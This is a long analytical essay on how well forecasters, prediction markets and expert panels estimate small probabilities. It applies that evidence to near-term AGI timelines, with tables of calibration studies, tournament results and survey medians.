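The agency's questions weren't meant to test small probabilities. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the question writers picked events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, since nobody learns much from questions that almost everyone gets right.

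Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for rare events, because it gives very different penalties to the last two mistakes in the table, which the Brier score treats the same. But it also makes luck matter more. A forecaster who correctly gives each of a thousand independent events a 0.1% chance has a 63% chance of seeing at least one happen. Each event that happens brings a penalty of 6.9 points, about 500 times the average extra penalty for saying 0.1% instead of 1% when the truth is 1%. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters a reason to think about small probabilities, but it still takes a long record to show who estimates them well.

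### How much does precision matter near zero?

If forecasters can't tell nearby probabilities apart, rounding their forecasts shouldn't make them less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, covering 380 questions. They divided the probability scale into equal categories, rounded each forecast to the middle of its category, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

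| Number of categories | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 2 | 31% | 562% |

A few questions with very large losses raised the superforecasters' averages, but their median losses were still 10%, 55% and 142%. This is good evidence that vague language loses information, especially from the best forecasters.

The researchers also looked at forecasts between 0% and 14%, which they rounded to about 7%. Rounding made superforecasters' Brier scores 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For all forecasters together, it made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median, and it improved both under the logarithmic score. Many ordinary forecasters were so overconfident near zero that 7% did as well as the number they had chosen.

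The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because accurate forecasts of very unlikely events already have tiny Brier scores. Forecasting 7% for an event with a 1% chance adds 0.0036 to an expected score of 0.0099, an increase of more than a third. The same six-point error on an event with a 20% chance raises the expected score by only about 2%.

The study also can't show that anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%. By its measure, the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal categories, each about nine percentage points wide, so 1% and 0.1% both fall in the lowest. Friedman and colleagues also had to change the 19% of forecasts that were exactly 0% or 100% to 1% and 99% before they could calculate logarithmic scores.

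Most of these forecasts were also short-term. On average, they were made 76 days before the question closed, and about one in eight was both extreme (at most 5% or at least 95%) and made in the last two weeks. Estimating a 1% chance of a coup in the next ten days is a different skill from estimating a 1% chance of an invention in the next nine years.

### Unlikely statements that were often true

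People without a forecasting record can do much worse. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, asking them to estimate the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were also overconfident, but less so. Outcomes they gave a 95% chance happened closer to 85% of the time, and if their errors were symmetrical, outcomes they gave a 5% chance happened about 15% of the time.

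The officials answered from intuition, and most of their questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Considered forecasts might be better. Reading a two-minute text about the overconfidence of earlier groups helped, with an average Brier score of 0.274 for people who read it and 0.291 for those who didn't. But answering 50% to every question would have given a better score, 0.25.

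These results are a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of 10%, but they don't show how to correct a forecast of 0.1%. Going from 10% to 32% multiplies the odds by about four, and doing the same to a 0.1% forecast gives 0.4%. Going from 10% to 32% also divides the log-odds by about three, from −9.5 decibels to −3.3, and doing that to a 0.1% forecast takes it from −30 decibels to −10, or 9%. Both corrections fit the officials' answers at 10%, but they differ by a factor of more than twenty at 0.1%.

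Whether people overestimate or underestimate a small probability can depend on how they learn about it. In many experiments, people who read the odds of a gamble overestimate small probabilities, and Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, accepts this result as robust under those conditions. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. Small samples explain part of this. Someone who watches 20 rounds of a game with a 1% chance of a jackpot in each round has an 82% chance of seeing no jackpot.

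Forecasters learn about AGI in both ways, by reading vivid accounts of it and by having seen every past year end without it. So they can't tell from this research whether to raise or lower their probabilities.

### Reading a probability from a market price

Prediction markets have much more data than tournaments. On Kalshi, an American exchange, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and a "No" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. The site displays the last "Yes" price as a percentage, so a price of 8 cents looks like a probability of 8%.

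*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compares prices with outcomes for 46,282 "Yes" contracts and the matching "No" contracts, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. Prices were fairly accurate overall, but people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, a 60% loss on 5-cent contracts would mean that only 2% of them paid out.

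This pattern, in which bets on unlikely outcomes earn less than bets on likely ones, is called the longshot bias, and it is much older than online markets. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study by Ali of more than 20,000 horse races in which the betting overstated the chances of horses that were unlikely to win.

Kalshi's prices run from 1 to 99 cents in whole cents, so they can't represent a probability of 0.1% or 0.02%. If an event has a 0.02% chance and its contract costs the minimum of 1 cent, a buyer loses 98% of the stake on average, even if every trader knows the true probability.

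Fees add to the problem. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, a trader who accepted someone else's offer at a price of *P* dollars paid a fee of

0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*)

per contract, with the total rounded up to the next cent. On a large order this was 3.5% of the price at 50 cents, but nearly 7% at 1 cent. On a single 1-cent contract, the rounding doubled the cost. Whelan, in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, also shows with a model that the type of fee matters. Trading fees that are equal on both sides leave the price at the true probability, while fees on winnings generally don't.

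A trader who thinks a longshot is overpriced can bet against it, but this ties up money for a small gain, as a private nine-year bet against AGI would. If savings earn 3% a year, even someone certain that the answer is no should pay at most 77 cents for a "No" contract that pays $1 in nine years. "Yes" could therefore stay as high as 23 cents without giving that person a reason to bet against it, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake.

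A study of InTrade, an earlier market, supports this explanation. Bürgi and colleagues report that Page and Clemen found longshots overpriced well over ten days before closing, but no significant error near the end. Tied-up money can't explain much of the bias on Kalshi, however, because Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days. In their model, modest disagreement among traders and a small tendency to overestimate low probabilities are enough to produce the bias.

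When traders disagree, the price may not equal their average belief either. In a simple model by the economist Charles Manski, a price *p* is consistent with any average belief from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². At a price of 1 cent, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.01% to about 2%.

The largest recent study, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), analysed 588 million trades on another market, Polymarket, up to March 2026. Its figures imply that, among questions with a known outcome, contracts bought for less than 10 cents cost about 1.2 cents on average and paid out just under 1% of the time. That is close, but the 95% interval for how often they paid out is wide, from about 0.6% to 1.3%, despite 101 million such purchases, because huge numbers of them were bets on the same events.

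Whether longshots looked overpriced or underpriced depended on how the researchers weighted the results. Buyers of longshots lost 19% when the researchers pooled all the money, and 6% when every question had equal weight. But buyers gained 4% when the researchers grouped related questions, such as those about different candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight. Returns tended to be worse in groups with many questions and in groups that attracted more money.

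Results also varied by subject. With all the money pooled, buyers of longshots lost 46% in politics but had no clear loss in sports. The losses on Polymarket also persisted in markets without fees, and where sellers needed less cash to bet against a longshot, so neither fees nor cash requirements can fully explain them. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares Kalshi with Polymarket and warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration. A market's good record on football is therefore weak evidence that its prices for AI milestones are accurate.

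Market prices can also overstate the small probability that several events will all happen. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, used 23 million Kalshi sports trades to study parlays, bets that pay only if several predictions all come true. Parlays cost more than the product of the prices of their parts, even when those separate prices were almost perfectly calibrated, and the excess grew with the number of parts.

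### Right about the event, wrong about the loss

Taleb, a former options trader, objects to judging people by yes-or-no forecasts. He argues that accuracy about whether something happens is a poor guide to how much someone gains or loses when it does. He tells of a trader who thought the market would probably go up but bet that it would fall, because a fall, though unlikely, could be enormous.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people. Multiplying one million by 1% gives 10,000 expected deaths, but that treats every such pandemic as killing exactly a million. For quantities that follow a bell curve, the correct figure is only about 8% higher than this shortcut gives, at a threshold with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded. But wars, earthquakes and epidemics have fat tails, meaning that rare extreme cases account for much of the total. For the curve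 behind the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land, Taleb puts the correct figure at more than seven times the shortcut. If pandemic deaths followed that curve, the expected deaths would be over 70,000.

The Brier score does not weight questions by importance. The maximum penalty on any question is 1 point, whether the surprise is a lost by-election or a world war. A forecaster could therefore rank first despite failing to predict the most important event.

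This is a strong argument against treating a tournament score as a measure of how well someone manages risk. But the probability still matters. In the pandemic example, replacing 1% with 0.02% divides the expected deaths by 50, a bigger change than the factor of seven from the fat tail. Taleb also accepts that some outcomes, such as who wins an election, are yes-or-no. Whether AGI arrives by a given date can be a yes-or-no question too if forecasters define it carefully, though the consequences of AGI can't be reduced to one.

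Tetlock and colleagues reply that people who want precautions against disasters also rely on probabilities, even if they don't state them. Someone has to decide which worst-case stories to take seriously, or anyone with an alarming story could block any technology. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They also think short-term forecasts can help with larger risks, since a small naval clash may be an early sign of war.

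Tetlock and colleagues concede that forecasting skill may be less useful for rare events. In one of their illustrations, superforecasters' warnings catch half of all real crises but also give a false alarm in 16% of the cases where nothing happens. If 30 of 100 possible crises are real, the warnings catch 15 and give 11 false alarms. If only 1 in 1,000 is real, there are about 320 false alarms for each crisis caught. The researchers expect the benefit of their training to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but they wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

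## How have forecasts that called AI milestones unlikely turned out?

Since 2021, forecasters have made numerical forecasts of dozens of AI milestones, and enough deadlines have passed to compare those forecasts with what happened. Hardly any were below 1%, so they can't directly test a figure like Bouchard's 0.02%, but they can show whether people who thought a milestone unlikely were wrong more often than they expected. Confident predictions of fast progress also count, because someone who is 99% sure that a technology will arrive by a certain date is giving a 1% chance that it won't.

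In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started one of the first contests, asking professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests over the next four years. On MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, the central forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but the best system scored 50%. The forecasters were also about ten percentage points too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but slightly too high on a test of recognising images altered to fool the system. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where results were far into the upper tail of their predictions. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were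 still too low.

### Four surprises in one tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the expert and superforecaster estimates of human extinction, also included questions about the next few years. It ran from June to October 2022, and *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that helped other people forecast better. Yet four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

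By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The largest surprise came that July, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to this result and to the scores AI systems reached on three tests, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text.

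| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose a reader suspects that AI milestones to which superforecasters give a 2.3% chance really happen 20% of the time. The gold medal was about 9 times (20 / 2.3) as likely if that is true as if the superforecasters are well calibrated, so a reader who had put the suspicion at 10% should raise it to about 50%. The medal is much weaker evidence of a smaller error. If such milestones really happen 5% of the time, the medal was only about twice as likely as it would be if the superforecasters were well calibrated.

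Milestones that didn't happen are also evidence. When forecasters give a milestone a 2.3% chance, its not happening is 1.22 times as likely if they are well calibrated as if the true rate is 20%, so eleven such cases would cancel the effect of the medal. Many of the tournament's resolved questions did concern unlikely events that never occurred, but most of these had nothing to do with AI, and the absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence about whether someone understands language models. The medal also stands out because it was such a surprise, and a reader who treats the most surprising of 38 results as a random one will exaggerate the forecasters' errors.

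The four AI results can't count as four separate tests either. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, compared with 1 in 500 for the experts' numbers, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same general progress in language models. In the extreme case, any advance that is enough for the medal also brings the three scores, so the probability of all four is just the probability of the medal. The results then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably between these two, so the experts' numbers for AI were better, but four results are too few to show by how much.

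### Equally accurate overall

The experts were no more accurate over all 38 questions combined. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

Climate technology helps to explain why the experts lost their advantage. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate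 on climate, so always expecting more progress would not have been a good rule.

Individual participants also failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the quantities moved slowly and many of the possible disasters didn't happen. The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Forecasters should therefore check what the trend implies before they give an AI milestone a low probability because it feels far away.

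The institute found no clear relationship between how well people forecast in the short run and how much they worried about long-run disasters, with correlations close to zero for every risk it examined. So the superforecasters' surprise at the Olympiad doesn't show that their 0.38% for extinction by AI was too low. Someone can expect fast progress and still think that people will survive it. But 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill, which would hide a modest relationship if one existed.

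More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 99 to 91, which would hardly help to choose between them.

### A panel that keeps being asked

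The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. People who have used today's systems may make better forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting evidence on this since 2025 through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take the surveys, and the institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

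Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming-contest problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that the best model at the time solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The median expert on the panel predicted a best score on the hard problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December. The institute's report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the results were published.

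The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is based on only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three, so the jump would have looked smaller if it had been measured by counting every problem that any model could solve. Still, the question was about the best score, and the experts had not expected 33% until 2030.

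In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a programming task AI would be able to complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by the time a skilled person needs for the task. At the time, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model from Anthropic that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median. The experts' and superforecasters' medians would be right only if progress almost stopped for more than seven months.

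On both questions, progress was faster than forecasters expected, but neither outcome was one they had called "extremely unlikely". A forecaster gives a 50% chance to a result above their own median, so a single such result is no surprise. Several in a row are stronger evidence that forecasters underestimate progress, although here too the same models may account for all of them. The panel has also given some smaller probabilities for outcomes that aren't yet known. For example, the median forecaster in every group gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2027 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time staff would each be worth $10 billion or more.

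Forecasters have also predicted when AI will outperform them. ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, compares AI forecasts with those of a group of superforecasters from 2024. On the panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that group in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably matched the group.

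Matching human forecasters isn't the same as beating them, and the comparison is difficult because the people answered one set of questions in 2024 and the machines are answering different ones now. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human benchmark hasn't changed for two years while the machines have improved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Still, contests in which people and machines answered the same questions had similar results. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate series of contests, ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin so small that it could easily be luck (Wilson,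 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had won clearly two years earlier.

### When optimists make the forecasts

A different group forecast AI progress in 2025, and some of its predictions were too high and others too low. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the public did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

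| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
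| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which scores changed so much, although some participants had help because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later so, as in the tournament, short-run accuracy didn't indicate whose long-run view was better.

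SWE-bench, the one benchmark on which forecasters expected too much, may itself have been faulty. Epoch AI doubted that bad questions explained the shortfall, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of them. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training, and the auditors found that this had happened too. The forecast of 88% may have been too high mainly because forecasters trusted the benchmark.

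The revenue forecast was nearly 50% too low, even though the participants were unusually optimistic about AI. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The companies were probably earning at an annual rate of about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, and many participants expected revenue to double or triple each year, but even tripling would have raised it to only $19.2 billion. The participants also gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon from "medium" to "high", which it did. Events with a 30% chance should happen often, but the error fits the results of a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Most of the specialists in that study thought that AI would not reach a certain threshold of biological skill until 2030, but it had already done so in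 early 2025.

Even the best of these forecasters can be too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimate of the brain's computing power appeared in the ten-step argument, finished third out of the 421. By early March, her January 2026 forecast for the length of programming tasks that year already looked too low. She thought at first that she had also been wrong to predict that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, but Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains that this turned out to be more ambiguous.

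### Promises that came due

The best-known errors in the other direction were predictions about changes in the world, not test scores. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. The *New York Times*' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

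A program may read a particular kind of scan as well as a specialist, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss the results with other doctors. Hospitals also have to decide who is responsible for a mistake. So Hinton misjudged the job as well as the technology. Anyone who predicts AGI from test scores risks doing the same, particularly if their definition requires AI to do whole jobs.

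Carmakers made similar promises. In 2016 Ford said that by 2021 it would have cars without steering wheels carrying paying passengers. Instead, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. But Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. By 2021, then, driverless taxis were in ordinary use somewhere but there was no mass service, and anyone who had given either outcome a 1% chance would have been surprised.

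These cases can't show how often confident predictions of fast progress fail, because people remember them for failing. The speakers also gave dates without probabilities, and a company that is raising money or selling cars has reasons to name an early date. The cases do show that someone can correctly predict what a technology will do and still be wrong by five years or more about when people will use it widely.

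In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, people were still writing much of the world's software. In October Amodei said the 90% figure was true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Critics, including Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that most listeners would have taken him to mean code in general, and that the prediction, read that way, had failed.

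Even at a single company, AI's share of the code depends on which lines count. Suppose an AI system produces 9,000 lines in a week and engineers write 1,000, so the AI has written 90% of the code. If the engineers keep all of their own lines but only 3,000 of the AI's, it has written 75% of the code the company uses. Neither figure measures how much faster the engineers work, since they may spend the time they save checking the AI's lines. Amodei could have avoided most of the argument by saying whose code he meant and how to count it.

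The verdict on a forecast can also depend on when someone grades it. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted very fast progress and sketched AI revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion a year. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rated this forecast well behind schedule, using reports from spring 2026 that put OpenAI at a little over $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion. By August, the *Business Times* had reported more than $40 billion for OpenAI, and Reuters, citing one source, more than $65 billion for Anthropic. By those figures, the two companies had passed $100 billion together, though neither had done so alone.

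*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was only 80.9% at the end of that year. In early 2026 its authors graded their forecast and concluded that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of their descriptions of what AI would be like had proved accurate.

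One of their errors was to overestimate how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, acknowledged this when it discussed the grades. It had made the estimate before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. The group thought that by late 2025 AI was helping about as much as the group had originally assumed for the start of the year. It argued that this made its grade look worse than it should, because the help had grown a lot from a lower starting point. That is a fair point about the speed of change, but a forecaster who misjudges the present will usually get the date of a milestone wrong too.

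Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would delay the scenario without ruling it out. The end of 2027 was about 32 months away when the scenario was published, and at 65% of the pace the same progress would take about 49 months, until spring 2029. This assumes that the pace stays the same and that the scenario was otherwise correct, and the grades for 2025 can't establish either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the scenario authors' own expected dates slightly earlier.

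## What do small probabilities for transformative AI by a given date rest on?

Bouchard defended her forecast of less than one chance in 1,000 for AGI by the end of 2032 by noting that AI experts and superforecasters put the median year for AGI after 2045. She wrote that she looked much less like an outlier next to them. But forecasters who agree on the median, the year by which they give AGI an even chance of having arrived, can still differ by a factor of thousands in the probability they give to AGI in the next few years.

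### What a late median leaves open

Suppose several people in 2026 share a median date of 2050 for AGI. One thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, which works out at 2.8%. The others think the date follows a bell curve centred on 2050, but they disagree about its standard deviation, or how spread out the curve is.

| Belief about the date | By 2030 | By 2034 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
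| Same chance every year | 11% | 21% | 33% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 8 years | 0.6% | 2.3% | 11% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 4.5 years | 0.0004% | 0.02% | 1.3% |

The narrowest curve matches Bouchard's later ceiling of 0.02% by 2034. Someone who believes it has to be about 95% sure that AGI will arrive between 2041 and 2059, which is a very precise prediction about a technology nobody knows how to build. A constant yearly chance of AGI could also give 0.02%, but the median would then be about 28,000 years away. It is more reasonable to think that some obstacle rules AGI out until the late 2030s, but that belief requires evidence about the obstacle, which a median of 2050 doesn't provide.

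### What the expert panel said

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

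People often quote the 2050 without the 80%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the institute reports the median answer to each question separately.)

None of these answers is a probability for 2030 or 2034. The 25% chance by 2039 counts against a narrow curve, since a standard deviation of eight years would move the 25% date to about 2045. The experts' answers imply about a 7% chance by 2030 if the yearly chance stays constant until 2039, and about 2% if very short waits are rarer, so that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. But a panelist could give the same answers while thinking that AGI before 2035 was impossible.

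The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that Nate Silver devised. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium", the level of agriculture, and superforecasters gave nearly 32%. This is closer to a forecast of transformative AI than the AGI question is, and it doesn't depend on a prior 80%, but 2040 is still fourteen years away.

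### Who gives a number for the near future?

In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI system. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition of the general system as both too strict and too loose. It includes robotics, which lags behind, so AI could do most remote jobs before meeting it. It also doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system that met it could still be unable to do most of those jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

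In 2023, AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was an even chance by 2047. An older poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found a median of 2040 to 2050 for "high-level machine intelligence". The surveys were about a decade apart but gave similar dates, so the expected wait had shortened.

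In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

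Some well-known sceptics give no probabilities. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Even chance by | Near-date probability |
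|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | none |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | 50% by August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first "general" AI system | October 2032 | 50% by October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Scott Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027 |
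| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | none | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom says that AGI exists | none | 1% by 2030 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Bostrom says that AGI exists | none | 9% by 2030 |
| Karpathy | AGI | "about a decade" | none |
| LeCun | human-level AI | none | none |

Karpathy's estimate that AGI is a decade away is compatible with almost any near-term probability. If he meant a median, and the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is constant as long as it hasn't arrived yet, there is a 24% chance of AGI within four years. LeCun's claim is about one route to AGI and doesn't cover how soon another might work.

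Two of the groups in the table spread probability over the early years very differently. In 2023 the researchers' median date for AI that could do every task was 24 years away. A constant yearly chance would imply 11% by 2027, close to their combined answer of 10%. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters spread their probability much less evenly. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 of them gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. A constant yearly chance would imply about 8.5% by 2030, but the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. They may have expected the probability to rise steeply in later years, or doubted that Bostrom would say so even if AI met the Metaculus definition. Either way, estimating their 2030 answer from the 25% would have given a figure about eight times too high.

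The probability depends as much on the milestone as on the curve. Alexander distinguishes AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that actually does half of them, and gives a 25% chance that the gap between the two is under three years. Multiplying this by his 25% for AGI by 2027 gives about a 6% chance of both, if the two are independent. The chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge work by 2030 would be higher, because AGI could arrive slightly after 2027 and still reach that level of use in time. Even so, a person who gives AGI a one in four chance by 2027 could consistently call that outcome unlikely.

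### How the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers in its 2023 survey about occupations instead of tasks. They gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than the corresponding date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the gap as a framing effect, and adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

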